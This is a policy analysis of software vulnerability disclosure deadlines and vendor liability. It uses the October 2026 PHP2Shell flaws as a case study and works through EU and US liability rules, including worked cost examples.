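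Curl's team now keeps only serious flaws secret, so minor ones become public sooner. This suits a project whose scarcest resource is its maintainers' time, because an embargo takes work and keeping a minor flaw secret protects little. A longer deadline for minor flaws makes more sense for a vendor that has to test a fix and ship it to customers before it can disclose the flaw.

### The vendors' two warnings

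Vendors feared that a short deadline would make them fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones. Silvanovich replies that a gradual schedule should lead vendors to improve their processes until they can fix every reported flaw quickly. But that is a hope for 2028 and beyond, and until then the mix of deadlines will make the prioritization problem worse.

Suppose a vendor receives four equally serious reports on 1 March 2027, one each from Anthropic, Project Zero, the Zero Day Initiative and OpenAI, and rates them all medium. Anthropic will publish on 15 April, Project Zero on 30 April and the Zero Day Initiative around 29 June. OpenAI has set no date. A vendor that fixes flaws in order of publication date would repair OpenAI's last, even if it were the most dangerous of the four. A single deadline for all finders would remove this distortion, but vendors could then no longer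 use publication dates to decide which flaw to fix first.

The other warning was that vendors who could not meet a deadline might stop trying. In response, Project Zero is shortening its deadline in steps, giving vendors almost 14 months' notice of the 30-day limit. Silvanovich concedes that an immediate cut could have exposed unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving.

The steps are sensible, but the early signs conflict. In the latest quarter, which covers only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws, the Zero Day Initiative's median rose to 148 days, the highest in its series and well past its own limit. Chrome's developers fixed flaws from reports that credited an AI system in a median of 16 to 26 days, which would satisfy even the 2028 rule. Those reports may have been clearer or concerned easier bugs. Before Project Zero moves from 60 days to 30, it could publish the share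 of vendors that met the 60-day deadline, since it will keep tracking fixes. If a fifth of flaws still missed the deadline by a month or more in late 2027, postponing the last step would be safer.

### Pacing, batching and the quality of reports

A deadline is easier to meet if the finder doesn't send more flaws than the recipient can fix, so Anthropic tries to agree on a pace before sending a large batch. Actively exploited flaws are exempt.

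The right number of unfixed reports for a project to have at once is its repair rate multiplied by the deadline. A project that fixes two flaws a week can fix about 25 within 90 days, 17 within 60 and 8 within 30. If a finder sent it 50 reports at once under a 30-day deadline, 42 flaws would become public without a fix. If the finder instead sent 8 at first and then 2 a week, the project could meet every deadline, and the finder would send the last report after 21 weeks.

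While the fiftieth flaw waits 21 weeks on the finder's list, somebody else may find it. The chance of that is 68% at the high rediscovery rate and about 2% at the low rate, so the finder should send the most dangerous flaws first. Including the wait, a flaw with a 30-day deadline can go unpublished for half a year.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) makes a similar point with a mathematical model of a company's repair queue. The modellers assumed that triage gets worse as the queue grows, and concluded that faster discovery does not protect a company unless it can also repair faster. The conclusion follows largely from the assumption, but curl's experience suggests the assumption is realistic.

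An agreement with one finder also leaves out all the others. Public records credited 10,326 different finders with flaws in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier, according to Lbath and colleagues, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups never credited before. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more cases in which several parties must coordinate, because AI-assisted finders are auditing the same basic code. A single published limit for everybody would work better. For example, the maintainer could accept eight open reports at a time, and finders could agree to start counting toward their deadlines only when a report entered that group. A finder with evidence of an attack would need to be able to skip the queue.

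Batching reports can save work when flaws share a cause. Ten reports of the same mistake in ten functions may need only one repair, one round of tests and one release, but only if they arrive together. Microsoft releases updates once a month, so a flaw reported just before a release would probably not be fixed until the next one, four or five weeks later. A 30-day deadline could expire a few days before that. A finder could avoid this by sending non-urgent reports in a batch just after each release, which would give the vendor nearly a month to fix them.

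Neither company applies its short deadlines to every kind of report. Project Zero's policy assumes that vendors can reproduce the reported flaws, and Anthropic will not apply the new timelines to AI findings that no person has reviewed, including those from its OSS Scanner.

Recipients fix a larger share of flaws when reports are screened. Lbath and colleagues found that recipients had fixed 58% to 94% of the flaws reported by programmes that selected their reports carefully, and 5% to 26% of those reported in bulk. The programmes also differed in which software they examined and how long ago they had reported, so screening cannot explain the whole gap.

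A rule could start the deadline period only when a maintainer has received a test that triggers the flaw, the affected version and an explanation of how an attacker could reach it. A vendor might claim that a report was incomplete to gain time, but that would be hard to argue when anyone can run the test. Two reward programmes already require proof with each report, though nobody has measured the effect. A proposed patch is a less reliable sign of a report's quality, because a patch that blocks only one route to a flaw can convince a hurried maintainer that the flaw is fixed.

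## The PHP flaws of October 2026, followed through each clock

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws. Under the right conditions, either flaw let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. Researchers nicknamed the pair PHP2Shell, and both had been in PHP for more than a decade (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). The people involved have published dates for almost every step, so we can check what effect each deadline would have had.

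### The delay that no clock measured

The maintainers saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The Foundation is a nonprofit that pays several of PHP's developers. One of them noticed a deeper problem while fixing a bug found in PHP's first outside security audit in years. The security team suspected that an attacker could exploit it but found no way to do so, and gave priority to bugs with obvious effects.

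The team drafted several fixes, but some would have broken existing programs, some would have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and others would have forced changes in many extensions that other people maintain. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

At least 19 months passed between the discovery of the flaw and the first outside report of a working attack. No disclosure deadline applied, because the people who could fix the flaw had found it themselves.

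### Seventy-one days from report to patch

Counting from the first outside report, events went as follows:

- 11 August (Day 0): Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under OpenAI's Patch the Planet scheme, reported a working attack that it had found with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault on the same day.
- 24 August (Day 13): Wiz reported further ways to attack PHP through the fault. According to OpenAI, Wiz had found both flaws independently.
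- 16 October (Day 66): One of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built software packages, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard found the flaw that night with an AI model and a basic prompt, by its chief executive's account in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026).
- 17 October (Day 67): Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt, four days before the fixes, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).
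- 20 October (Day 70): The flaws' CVE identifiers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC, and the maintainers moved the release forward by a day.
- 21 October (Day 71): Chainguard published fixed packages at 07:41 UTC. The coordinated release followed at 14:00.
- 27 October (Day 77): Wiz reported that about two-thirds of the exposed machines were no longer vulnerable or no longer reachable.

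Four organisations found the same fault within 66 days, but this overstates how easily strangers would have found it. Calif was using OpenAI's model, and Chainguard knew that PHP was worth searching. Wiz's discovery is the clearest case of rediscovery, while Chainguard's suggests that a hint about which program contains a flaw can now be enough to find it overnight.

Nobody has publicly identified who made the attempt that Amazon recorded. It came three days before the leak became visible, so the person may have found the flaw independently, heard about it from someone under the embargo, or been testing it with permission.

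### What a disclosure deadline would have done

The maintainers and finders were working towards an agreed release date. The table shows what would have happened under the fixed deadlines that other finders use or plan to use, and under CISA's deadline for installing the fix.

| Clock | Start | End | Position of the fix at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days from the report | 11 August | 9 November | Out for 19 days |
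| 60 days from the report | 11 August | 10 October | 11 days away |
| 30 days from the report | 11 August | 10 September | 41 days away |
| 7 days from evidence of exploitation | 17 October | 24 October | Out for 3 days |
| CISA's deadline for federal agencies | 26 October | 29 October | Out for 8 days |

A 90-day deadline would have changed nothing. A strict 30-day deadline would have left most of the web exposed to a published flaw for almost six weeks, unless the threat of publication had made the maintainers work much faster. That is unlikely, because the Foundation's security staff had made the fix their top priority on 11 August and eventually worked through weekends and around the clock.

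Volker Dusch, the Foundation's AI security engineer in residence, explained in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) that the same mistake could occur in many places in PHP's code, and that missing one would have meant another release. Three developers did most of this work. Between July and mid-October, the team also published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

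The case for a 60-day deadline is better, because a release by 10 October would have come before Chainguard's discovery and the attempt that Amazon recorded, both of which happened in the following week. Some of the 71 days also went into preparing close to 100 vendors, and a smaller group might have been ready sooner. But Chainguard was still helping to test the fixes on 17 October, so a finder who published on 10 October would probably have done so before the fixes were finished. A flaw this hard to fix would have been a strong candidate for the exceptions that Project Zero and Anthropic allow.

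A 2024 deadline for deciding on a fix could have changed much more. The question had been open since that year, but the maintainers settled it within ten weeks of getting proof of the danger, which suggests that agreeing on a fix was harder than writing one. The security team has begun to change its process so that a majority can decide.

A duty to fix every suspected flaw within 90 days would overwhelm a small team, and most suspected flaws turn out to be harmless. A less demanding rule would give each postponed bug a review date, on which someone tries again to exploit it with the latest tools. It was reasonable in 2024 to judge that nobody could exploit this bug, but that judgement was wrong by August 2026.

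### The broken embargo

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, gave three reasons for publishing more than six hours early. He said the flaw had been easy to find, much about the coming fix was already public, and several security vendors had confirmed seeing exploits in the wild. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the vendors had seen only failed attempts to exploit it. The Foundation's security team knew of no working exploit in attackers' hands when the fixes came out.

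Barnes argues that Chainguard was wrong because somebody is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it. The early packages also let attackers compare the fixed version with the old one while other distributors were still preparing their own. Lorenc's side has some merit too, because members who wait for a successful attack act only after someone has been harmed. The two men also disagree about whether Chainguard warned the others. An embargo agreement could prevent much of this dispute by stating whether a failed attempt counts as exploitation and who decides.

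### Whether the CRA's 24 hours applied

The CRA's reporting duty had been in force for less than six weeks when the fixes came out, and it applied to few of the people working on them. PHP's volunteers are outside the Act, and the PHP Foundation, which is probably a steward, has no reporting duty until December 2027. A volunteer-run Linux distribution that packages PHP would be in much the same position. Companies that sell a Linux distribution or a device containing PHP did have the duty, but only for exploitation in their own products.

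It is hard to say when any of these companies could have known of such exploitation. Amazon's record of 17 October shows an attempt, which Amazon may have recognised only after the details came out. By 22 October, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

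The first claim of a real victim came on 23 October, when Unit 42, the research division of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked an intrusion at a European government agency to the flaws. Unit 42 withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attacker had got in (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*).

Better evidence came on 24 October, when attackers ran 35 commands on decoy servers set up by Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity. Karimi warned that his servers' configuration favoured the attack. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, adds that the evidence matched only one of the two flaws. CISA listed both as exploited on 26 October without naming victims or describing its evidence. The same day, the Israeli security company Dream said that attackers had used a chain of flaws to take over 25 servers,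 including some linked to the US government. Wiz's researchers had still seen no successful attack by 27 October, although partners had privately shown them exploits that worked against a variety of targets.

By the end of October, attackers had almost certainly succeeded at least occasionally, but nobody had shown that they had done so on a large scale. Whittaker concluded on 30 October that a wave of mass hacks had largely been averted.

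Suppose a Linux company recognised its own PHP package on one of Karimi's decoys on 24 October and accepted this as exploitation. It would have had to submit an early warning by 25 October, a notification by 27 October and a final report by 4 November, 14 days after the fix. The authorities would have learned little from the early warning, because OpenAI and its partners had already involved CISA and international partners in the response. The warning might have been more useful as a list of products that contained PHP. CRA filings are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether any manufacturer made one.

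### How quickly operators closed the gap

PHP's maintainers publish source code, and most operators install a package that someone else has built from it. The fix therefore had to pass through Linux distributors, the official images on Docker Hub (a library of ready-made software) and the images that others build on top of those. InfoQ reported that on the day of the release, operators had to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed package and how to tell that it had arrived.

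According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Japanese banks did the same. Filtering rules that Cloudflare and other firms had prepared during the embargo protected some sites that had not yet installed a patch.

By 27 October, Wiz's daily count of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet had fallen by about 67%, and the number of organisations with at least one such machine had fallen by 47.9%. The second figure is lower partly because an organisation leaves the count only once it has dealt with its last exposed machine. Wiz cannot distinguish patched machines from those upgraded, retired or disconnected, and changes in what it scans could affect the totals. Even so, a drop of nearly half in the number of affected organisations in six days is fast compared with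 the median of 43 days that Verizon found for listed flaws in 2025.

Publicity, advance preparation and fear of a mass attack are more likely causes of the fall than CISA's deadline of 29 October, and few other flaws will have all three. The deadline probably explains little, since it applied only to federal civilian agencies and most of the fall came before it.

Some operators could not have met a tighter deadline by patching. If CISA had required installation within three days of the release, as its new directive does for the most dangerous flaws, the deadline would have been 24 October. Oracle published its first list of affected products on 25 October and added to it the next day, when Cisco was still checking some of its own products. Owners of affected devices could have disconnected them, but only after suspecting that they contained PHP. Justin Timothy of the security company GuidePoint,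 whom Alspach quotes, expects small and medium-sized businesses to suffer most because they have no budget for a security team.

### Old versions and the flaw that waited

The fixes of 21 October covered the four PHP versions that the project still supports, but the flaws go back to version 5.4. Operators could get repaired source code for the older versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). Versions 7.3 and earlier got no official fix.

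Machines running those oldest versions left Wiz's count faster than the others. Their share of the exposed vulnerable machines fell from 8.3% to 5.7% in five days. If the 67% fall in vulnerable machines happened over the same five days, then for every 1,000 vulnerable machines at the start, the number running the oldest versions fell from 83 to about 19. That is a fall of 77%, compared with 66% for the rest. Owners of machines running the oldest versions had no patch to wait for, so they had to upgrade, disconnect or accept the danger. This supports giving operators of unsupported software a deadline to take it off the internet, even though no patching deadline can apply to them.

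The maintainers handled a related flaw differently. On 23 October they published an advisory without an emergency patch, left the repair to the next regular release and told operators to switch off one setting in the meantime. Dusch said an attack required very particular conditions and called the flaw minor in comparison. The advice of 21 October had already included the same change, so operators who had followed all of it were safe, but those who had only installed the update still had to switch off the setting. In effect the maintainers set a disclosure deadline of zero days, which was sensible because users could protect themselves without a patch and another rushed release would have taken more of the developers' time.

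### The five-stage process OpenAI drew from the case

OpenAI used the PHP response as the basis for a proposed process for critical flaws that affect many products at once. It expects to need one, because it says it has already found several other significant flaws and that such findings will increase sharply in the coming months. The stages, as Zorz (2026) describes them in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, are:

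1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also set AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that can protect many others get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, or a security company might write filtering rules.
3. Responders bring in governments. For PHP these included the White House, CISA and international partners.
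4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, responders publish guidance and keep helping operators to install the fix.

Maintainers decide which organisations to tell early based on how many others each one protects, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep the flaw secret. Each participant receives only what its job requires, which may be as little as signs of an attack to look for in its logs or as much as a working exploit. The group reconsiders the timetable if attackers use the flaw, news of it leaks, a public patch reveals it, or slow repairs are putting users at risk.

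The last of these conditions would have applied to the delay after 2024 only if somebody outside the security team had known about it. The process also starts with a confirmed flaw, and in 2024 the team had only a suspicion.

OpenAI has asked for advice on how long the embargo should last and how to weigh early notice against the risk of a leak, which grows with each additional member. If each member had a 0.5% chance of leaking during the embargo (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 20 members and 39% with 100. Telling most members only in the final days would reduce the risk, but distributors of old versions need the most time to prepare.

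It is also unclear how to repair old versions that no longer get security updates. A harder question is whether governments or operators should use a flaw to patch machines that they own or are authorised to manage but can no longer log in to. OpenAI imagines a permanent scan of the whole internet that warns the owners of vulnerable sites or patches the sites. This would reach neglected servers that deadlines cannot, but an automatic patch can break a working site, and OpenAI has not settled who would be responsible for the damage.

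## How liability for known flaws affects the decision to look and to fix

PHP's security team suspected a dangerous flaw for at least 19 months, but its members owed users nothing for the delay because PHP's licence rules out compensation. A company that sold a program with the same flaw might have had to pay for the harm. This liability gives vendors a reason to fix flaws quickly, but if it depends on what a vendor knew, it also gives them a reason not to search. A vendor that scans its code may find far more flaws than it can fix, and it then has a dated list of those it left open.

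### Five ways a flaw can become expensive

| Route | Who has to pay or answer | Whether the company's knowledge matters | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA fines | Manufacturers, to the state | Yes, for reporting and for the ban on selling products with known exploitable flaws | Reporting duty in force; other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, to injured individuals | No | Covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, where countries have passed the necessary laws |
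| US negligence law | Companies, to victims | Yes, including what reasonable care would have revealed | Rarely covers financial losses caused by software |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cases | Companies, to a federal regulator | Yes, as part of what counts as reasonable security | Available, but the agency's authority is disputed |
| SEC case against SolarWinds | A listed company and its security chief | Yes, because the SEC compared public statements with internal records | Dismissed for good in November 2025 |

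The CRA's highest fine, €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, applies to failures to report, to handle flaws properly, or to meet the Act's security requirements, according to Springlex's *Article 64 Penalties* (2024), which reproduces the Act's text. No authority appears to have fined anyone yet for breaking the reporting duty.

Regulators cannot fine firms with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets for missing the 24-hour deadline for an early warning, but they can fine them for missing the 72-hour deadline for a notification. Open-source stewards are exempt from all fines. The original wording, reproduced in Prighter's *Confidentiality and Penalties*, lifted only the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9 of the article. The fine for late reports is in paragraph 2, so, read literally, small firms got nothing from the exemption. A correction in July 2025 extended it to paragraph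 2, according to Sorena, a compliance company. Under the preamble, governments should not replace the lifted fines with other financial penalties.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault and treats software as a product (Covington, 2025). A victim therefore doesn't have to prove that the vendor knew of a flaw or was careless.

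The Directive does not cover most losses from cyberattacks. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged property, or the loss or corruption of private data. If a flaw let an attacker erase someone's family photographs, that person could claim. The power supplier in the earlier example could not recover the cost of the break-in from the Dutch manufacturer, and its customers would have to seek compensation for their stolen billing records under the GDPR.

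A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. It doesn't matter what the company itself had found, so it gains nothing by not looking for flaws. According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, it also cannot escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale if the cause was a missing update it could have supplied.

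Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that a recent correction moved the directive's starting date forward by a day. Delays in passing national laws matter more, because victims cannot normally use a directive against a private company until their country has written it into law. Baird (2026) counted three countries that had done so by September and twelve more with drafts.

American victims can sue for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, if faulty software injures them. Courts have allowed lawsuits over a heart monitor that burned a patient and a truck that stalled in an intersection. But most attacks cause only financial loss, which people generally cannot recover from a careless company under the economic loss rule. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser 2025) describes the result as near-immunity for software developers. The rule varies by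 state. In a lawsuit over a breach at the retailer Target, a court reviewed eleven states' versions and found that six did not clearly block the claims. But software vendors also disclaim liability in their licences, and American courts routinely enforce those terms. The EU's new Directive does not allow manufacturers to disclaim liability in this way, according to Reed Smith.

Companies that hold personal data face more risk than companies that write software. In California, people can claim $100 to $750 each if a business fails to maintain reasonable security and exposes their unencrypted data. A breach affecting 100,000 Californians could cost $10 million to $75 million, even if nobody proved a loss.

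The FTC treats poor security as an unfair or deceptive business practice, and in a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court accepted that poor security can be unfair. Some of the agency's cases turn on what a company knew. Equifax, a credit bureau, received a warning in March 2017 to install a fix, left a system unpatched, and lost the data of about 147 million people. In 2019 it agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the FTC, another federal agency and the states. In 2013 the FTC accused the phone maker HTC of several failings, including having no proper process for receiving outsiders' reports of flaws, which suggests that a company cannot avoid liability by preventing people from reporting flaws to it.

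Musser says the FTC's power to demand good security remains in doubt. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order because its requirement to provide reasonable security was too vague to enforce.

### The SolarWinds case

In 2020 the public learned that Russian state hackers had inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' network-management software. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about its security. The SEC's evidence included internal company files, such as a 2018 presentation in which an engineer called the company's remote access "not very secure".

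In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims. He accepted that misleading statements about security can amount to fraud, but rejected the SEC's argument that existing statutes set requirements for security itself. A narrow fraud claim survived until 20 November 2025, when the SEC dropped the case permanently. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that the agency was exercising its discretion and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

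American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders had feared the case would discourage security chiefs from documenting flaws. The claim that survived only partly supports this fear. It concerned a public description of the company's security that its internal records contradicted, so SolarWinds could have avoided the claim by publishing an accurate description. But a company can also avoid such a contradiction by keeping fewer records, which is easier than fixing its security or admitting weaknesses to customers.

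### When searching costs more than not searching

Suppose a vendor's products contain 1,000 hidden flaws, each with a 1% chance every year of causing €1 million of harm. Users can expect to lose €10 million a year. If the vendor searches, it finds all 1,000 flaws but can fix only 150 a year. Fixing those 150 at the start of the year reduces the expected harm to €8.5 million.

Suppose that victims recover their losses in 80% of cases where the law treats the flaw as known and in 20% of cases where it does not. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the cost of searching and repairing.

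| | Vendor does not look | Vendor finds all 1,000 and fixes 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to users | €10.0 million | €8.5 million |
| Vendor pays if only flaws it actually knew about count as known | €2.0 million | €6.8 million |
| Vendor pays if flaws it could have found also count as known | €8.0 million | €6.8 million |
| Vendor pays if courts ask only whether it prioritised fixes sensibly | €8.0 million | €1.7 million |

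If only actual knowledge counts, searching costs the vendor an extra €4.8 million a year, although it saves users €1.5 million. The vendor would benefit from searching only if it could fix more than 750 of the 1,000 flaws. If constructive knowledge also counts, the vendor is liable for flaws it should have found, so searching saves it €1.2 million.

In the last row, a vendor that searched for flaws and fixed them in a sensible order pays damages only when a court decides that the order was a bad one, which I assume happens in 20% of cases. A vendor that never searched has no such order to defend, so its victims recover damages 80% of the time.

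A vendor can also find 150 flaws, fix them and stop looking. It then has no list of open flaws, so it pays only €1.7 million if liability depends on actual knowledge. This would do no damage if all flaws were equally dangerous, because fixing any 150 would prevent the same harm. Suppose instead that 100 of the flaws each have a 5.5% chance of causing €1 million of harm and the other 900 each have a 0.5% chance, which keeps the total expected harm at €10 million.

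| | Does not look | Finds 150 at random and fixes them | Finds all 1,000 and fixes the worst 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to users | €10.0 million | €8.5 million | €4.25 million |
| Vendor pays, actual knowledge | €2.0 million | €1.7 million | €3.4 million |
| Vendor pays, constructive knowledge | €8.0 million | €6.8 million | €3.4 million |
| Vendor pays, sensible prioritisation | €8.0 million | €6.8 million | €0.85 million |

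The full search halves the harm compared with the partial one, but the vendor pays twice as much for doing it if liability depends on actual knowledge. Regulators would struggle to notice a vendor that stopped early, because it does search and fixes everything it finds.

Outsiders' reports reduce the advantage of not searching, but slowly. In the first example, if outsiders report 300 of the 1,000 flaws and the vendor fixes 150 of those, a vendor that doesn't search pays €2.6 million, still much less than the €6.8 million it pays if it searches.

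Under the prioritisation rule, victims recover less and the vendor has less reason to hire people to fix flaws. In the first example, each extra fix prevents €10,000 of expected harm. It saves the vendor €8,000 under constructive knowledge but only €2,000 under the prioritisation rule. If a fix costs €5,000, the vendor would pay for more fixes only under constructive knowledge. Courts applying the prioritisation rule would therefore also have to ask whether the vendor employed enough people for the number of flaws in its products. Otherwise, a vendor could satisfy the rule by ranking its flaws well while employing too few people to fix them.

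### What lawyers stopped writing down

The best evidence on how companies respond to liability is about how they investigate break-ins. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others, including 23 with lawyers who handle breaches.

American companies can often keep communications with their lawyers, and documents prepared for a lawsuit, out of their opponents' hands. Lawyers therefore hire the investigators themselves, hoping that this protection, called privilege, will cover the findings. In 2020 and 2021, courts ordered the bank Capital One and the convenience-store chain Rutter's to hand over investigators' reports. Many of the lawyers responded by having less put in writing:

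- **Final reports.** None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write one, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.
- **Recommendations.** One lawyer did not want a report listing nine improvements in case the client made only three and then suffered an attack that one of the other six would have stopped.
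- **Descriptions of weaknesses.** A former investigator recalled two or three days of argument with lawyers who did not want a report to say that a particular server was vulnerable.
- **Warnings before a breach.** Some lawyers toned down security assessments, and one told the assessors to leave an alarming report as a draft.

The lawyer with the nine improvements faced the same problem as the vendor with 1,000 flaws, since a list of known weaknesses is a legal risk to anyone who cannot fix them all. Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the client's security had been good, so the worst cases were the least likely to be documented. Investigators said that without a report, IT staff had nothing to show managers when they asked for money. Many lawyers thought spoken advice was enough, though several disagreed.

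Interviews cannot establish how common these practices are, and investigators have a commercial interest in writing reports. The lawyers' accounts are more persuasive because they describe the lawyers' own unflattering conduct. The study did not measure whether companies with fewer records suffered more breaches afterwards. *Lessons Lost*, a companion paper by Woods, Böhme and colleagues, is not independent confirmation because it comes from the same team and also draws on 69 interviews.

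Most of the study's interviewees thought that companies rarely avoided security tests for fear of creating evidence against themselves, because the benefits of testing far outweighed the legal risk. Some lawyers disagreed. The interviews took place before a cheap AI scan could produce thousands of findings, and a list that long is a greater legal risk than an ordinary test report.

*Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) summarises an article by two Greenberg Traurig lawyers, who report that federal courts have narrowed the protection for forensic reports. The lawyers advise companies to assume that privilege will not cover communications with a forensic firm.

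Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting incident response records whether or not a lawyer is involved, while requiring companies to disclose specified forensic evidence. The proposal needs both parts because confidentiality alone would help companies hide their failures, and disclosure alone would give them another reason not to write anything down. CIRCIA does something similar on a smaller scale, since a company doesn't lose privilege by reporting an incident to CISA.

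The prioritisation rule would also change what lawyers want in writing. If a court asks whether the company chose sensibly, the company's best defence is a dated list of everything it found, with its reasons for the order of repairs. The lawyer who kept nine recommendations out of a report would want all nine included, and an explanation of why the client started with those three.

### The case for making vendors pay

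The main argument for liability, as for disclosure deadlines, is that vendors bear only part of the harm their flaws cause. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025) adds that companies may not know which flaws exist in the outside code they use. After the Log4j flaw became public in 2021, many had to scramble to find out whether their systems contained it. A company that would have to pay for the harm from such a flaw has a reason to keep an inventory of the outside code it uses in advance.

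The argument over software liability is decades old, and DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) surveyed 123 articles on it. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created, proposed making companies that assemble finished products liable for attacks on "known and unpatched vulnerabilities". The Biden administration called for liability legislation in 2023, but Congress had not passed any three years later, according to vtrandy's newsletter *Cybersecurity's Original Sin*. The newsletter also reports that BSA, a software industry group, argued that liability would distract companies from more valuable work. BSA's members would have to pay, but curl's experience shows that distraction is a real risk when most reports concern minor flaws.

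The effect of the Solarium proposal would depend on what "known" means. If it covers only what the vendor knows, a vendor could reduce its liability by not looking for flaws. If it means publicly known, the vendor cannot avoid liability by staying ignorant, but liability starts only once attackers can read about the flaw too.

Musser objects to any rule that covers security flaws and leaves out other mistakes. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update, apparently without adequate testing, that shut down computers around the world and caused about $10 billion in losses. CrowdStrike would owe nothing under most proposals because no attacker was involved. Linkos Group, a Ukrainian maker of accounting software, could be liable for similar losses in 2017, when state-backed hackers hid the NotPetya malware in its product, although it almost certainly could not have stopped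 them. Musser also expects vendors to rush out badly tested patches for low-risk flaws if security flaws are the only mistakes they have to pay for.

He would instead treat software developers like other professionals who can commit malpractice, and limit claims to clients with a contract or something close to one. This would protect volunteers, who have no contract with most of their users, but it would also exclude many victims. The power supplier could sue the Dutch manufacturer, but the people whose bank details the attacker copied could not.

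Evidence that liability speeds up repairs is thin. Kesari's study of victims' right to sue and Temizkan and colleagues' study of legal pressure had encouraging results, but neither covered general liability for flawed software. The Product Liability Directive offers a better test because it protects individuals but not businesses. Researchers could compare how quickly the same vendors fix flaws in consumer products and in products they sell only to companies, before and after December 2026. If fixes came 20 days sooner for consumer products and five days sooner for business products, liability would be a plausible cause of the difference. The comparison should leave out code that both kinds of product share, since one fix would serve both.

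Any liability law also has to set a standard. *On Software Liabilities* (Schneier, 2024) describes a proposal by Jim Dempsey, who concluded that every branch of law he considered led to the same question: "How buggy is too buggy?" Dempsey would combine liability for product defects with a safe harbour for vendors that follow good development practices. A prioritisation rule partly avoids his question, because a court can judge the order of repairs without deciding how many flaws are acceptable.

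### Whether an AI scan is becoming part of reasonable care

Negligence law can require a precaution before most companies have adopted it. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but radios were cheap and the losses were large. A court could apply the same reasoning to a vendor that declines to run an inexpensive scan on widely used software.

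Simon, Silverstein and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, expect plaintiffs to cite the availability of AI tools as evidence of what counts as reasonable. They also warn that regulators and customers are unlikely to accept repairs that take weeks rather than minutes. They are lawyers who advise companies on this risk, and their warning about repair times is overstated. Browser developers, who are among the fastest, took an average of 37 days just to release fixes they had already written.

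Regulators are moving in the same direction more cautiously. On 21 May 2026 New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, sent companies two letters about the most capable AI models. *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (Alvarez, Gaul and colleagues, 2026) says the letters create no new legal requirements but signal that the department expects companies to take concrete steps. Alston & Bird quotes the department's advice that the best preparation includes "timely and comprehensive vulnerability identification and remediation". After a breach, a plaintiff's lawyer could use such a letter to argue that the company had been warned.

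No court appears to have ruled that a company was negligent because it did not scan its code with AI. Relying on AI could also create liability. Security Boulevard's *Whack-a-Mole on Steroids* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will ask whether trusting an autonomous scanner was negligent, and notes that there is little law on who pays if an automatic patch corrupts a database or disables a medical device.

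The price of a scan is a poor guide to whether requiring one is reasonable. In Contrast Security's example, the $315 scan led to $128,000 of review before any repairs. That review is clearly worth paying for if you are the vendor in the second example above, whose full search and best 150 fixes prevent €5.75 million of harm a year, but not if you are a ten-person firm whose program might cause €50,000 of harm a year. A court that considered only the $315 would require both to scan, leaving the small firm with thousands of findings it could not afford to check.

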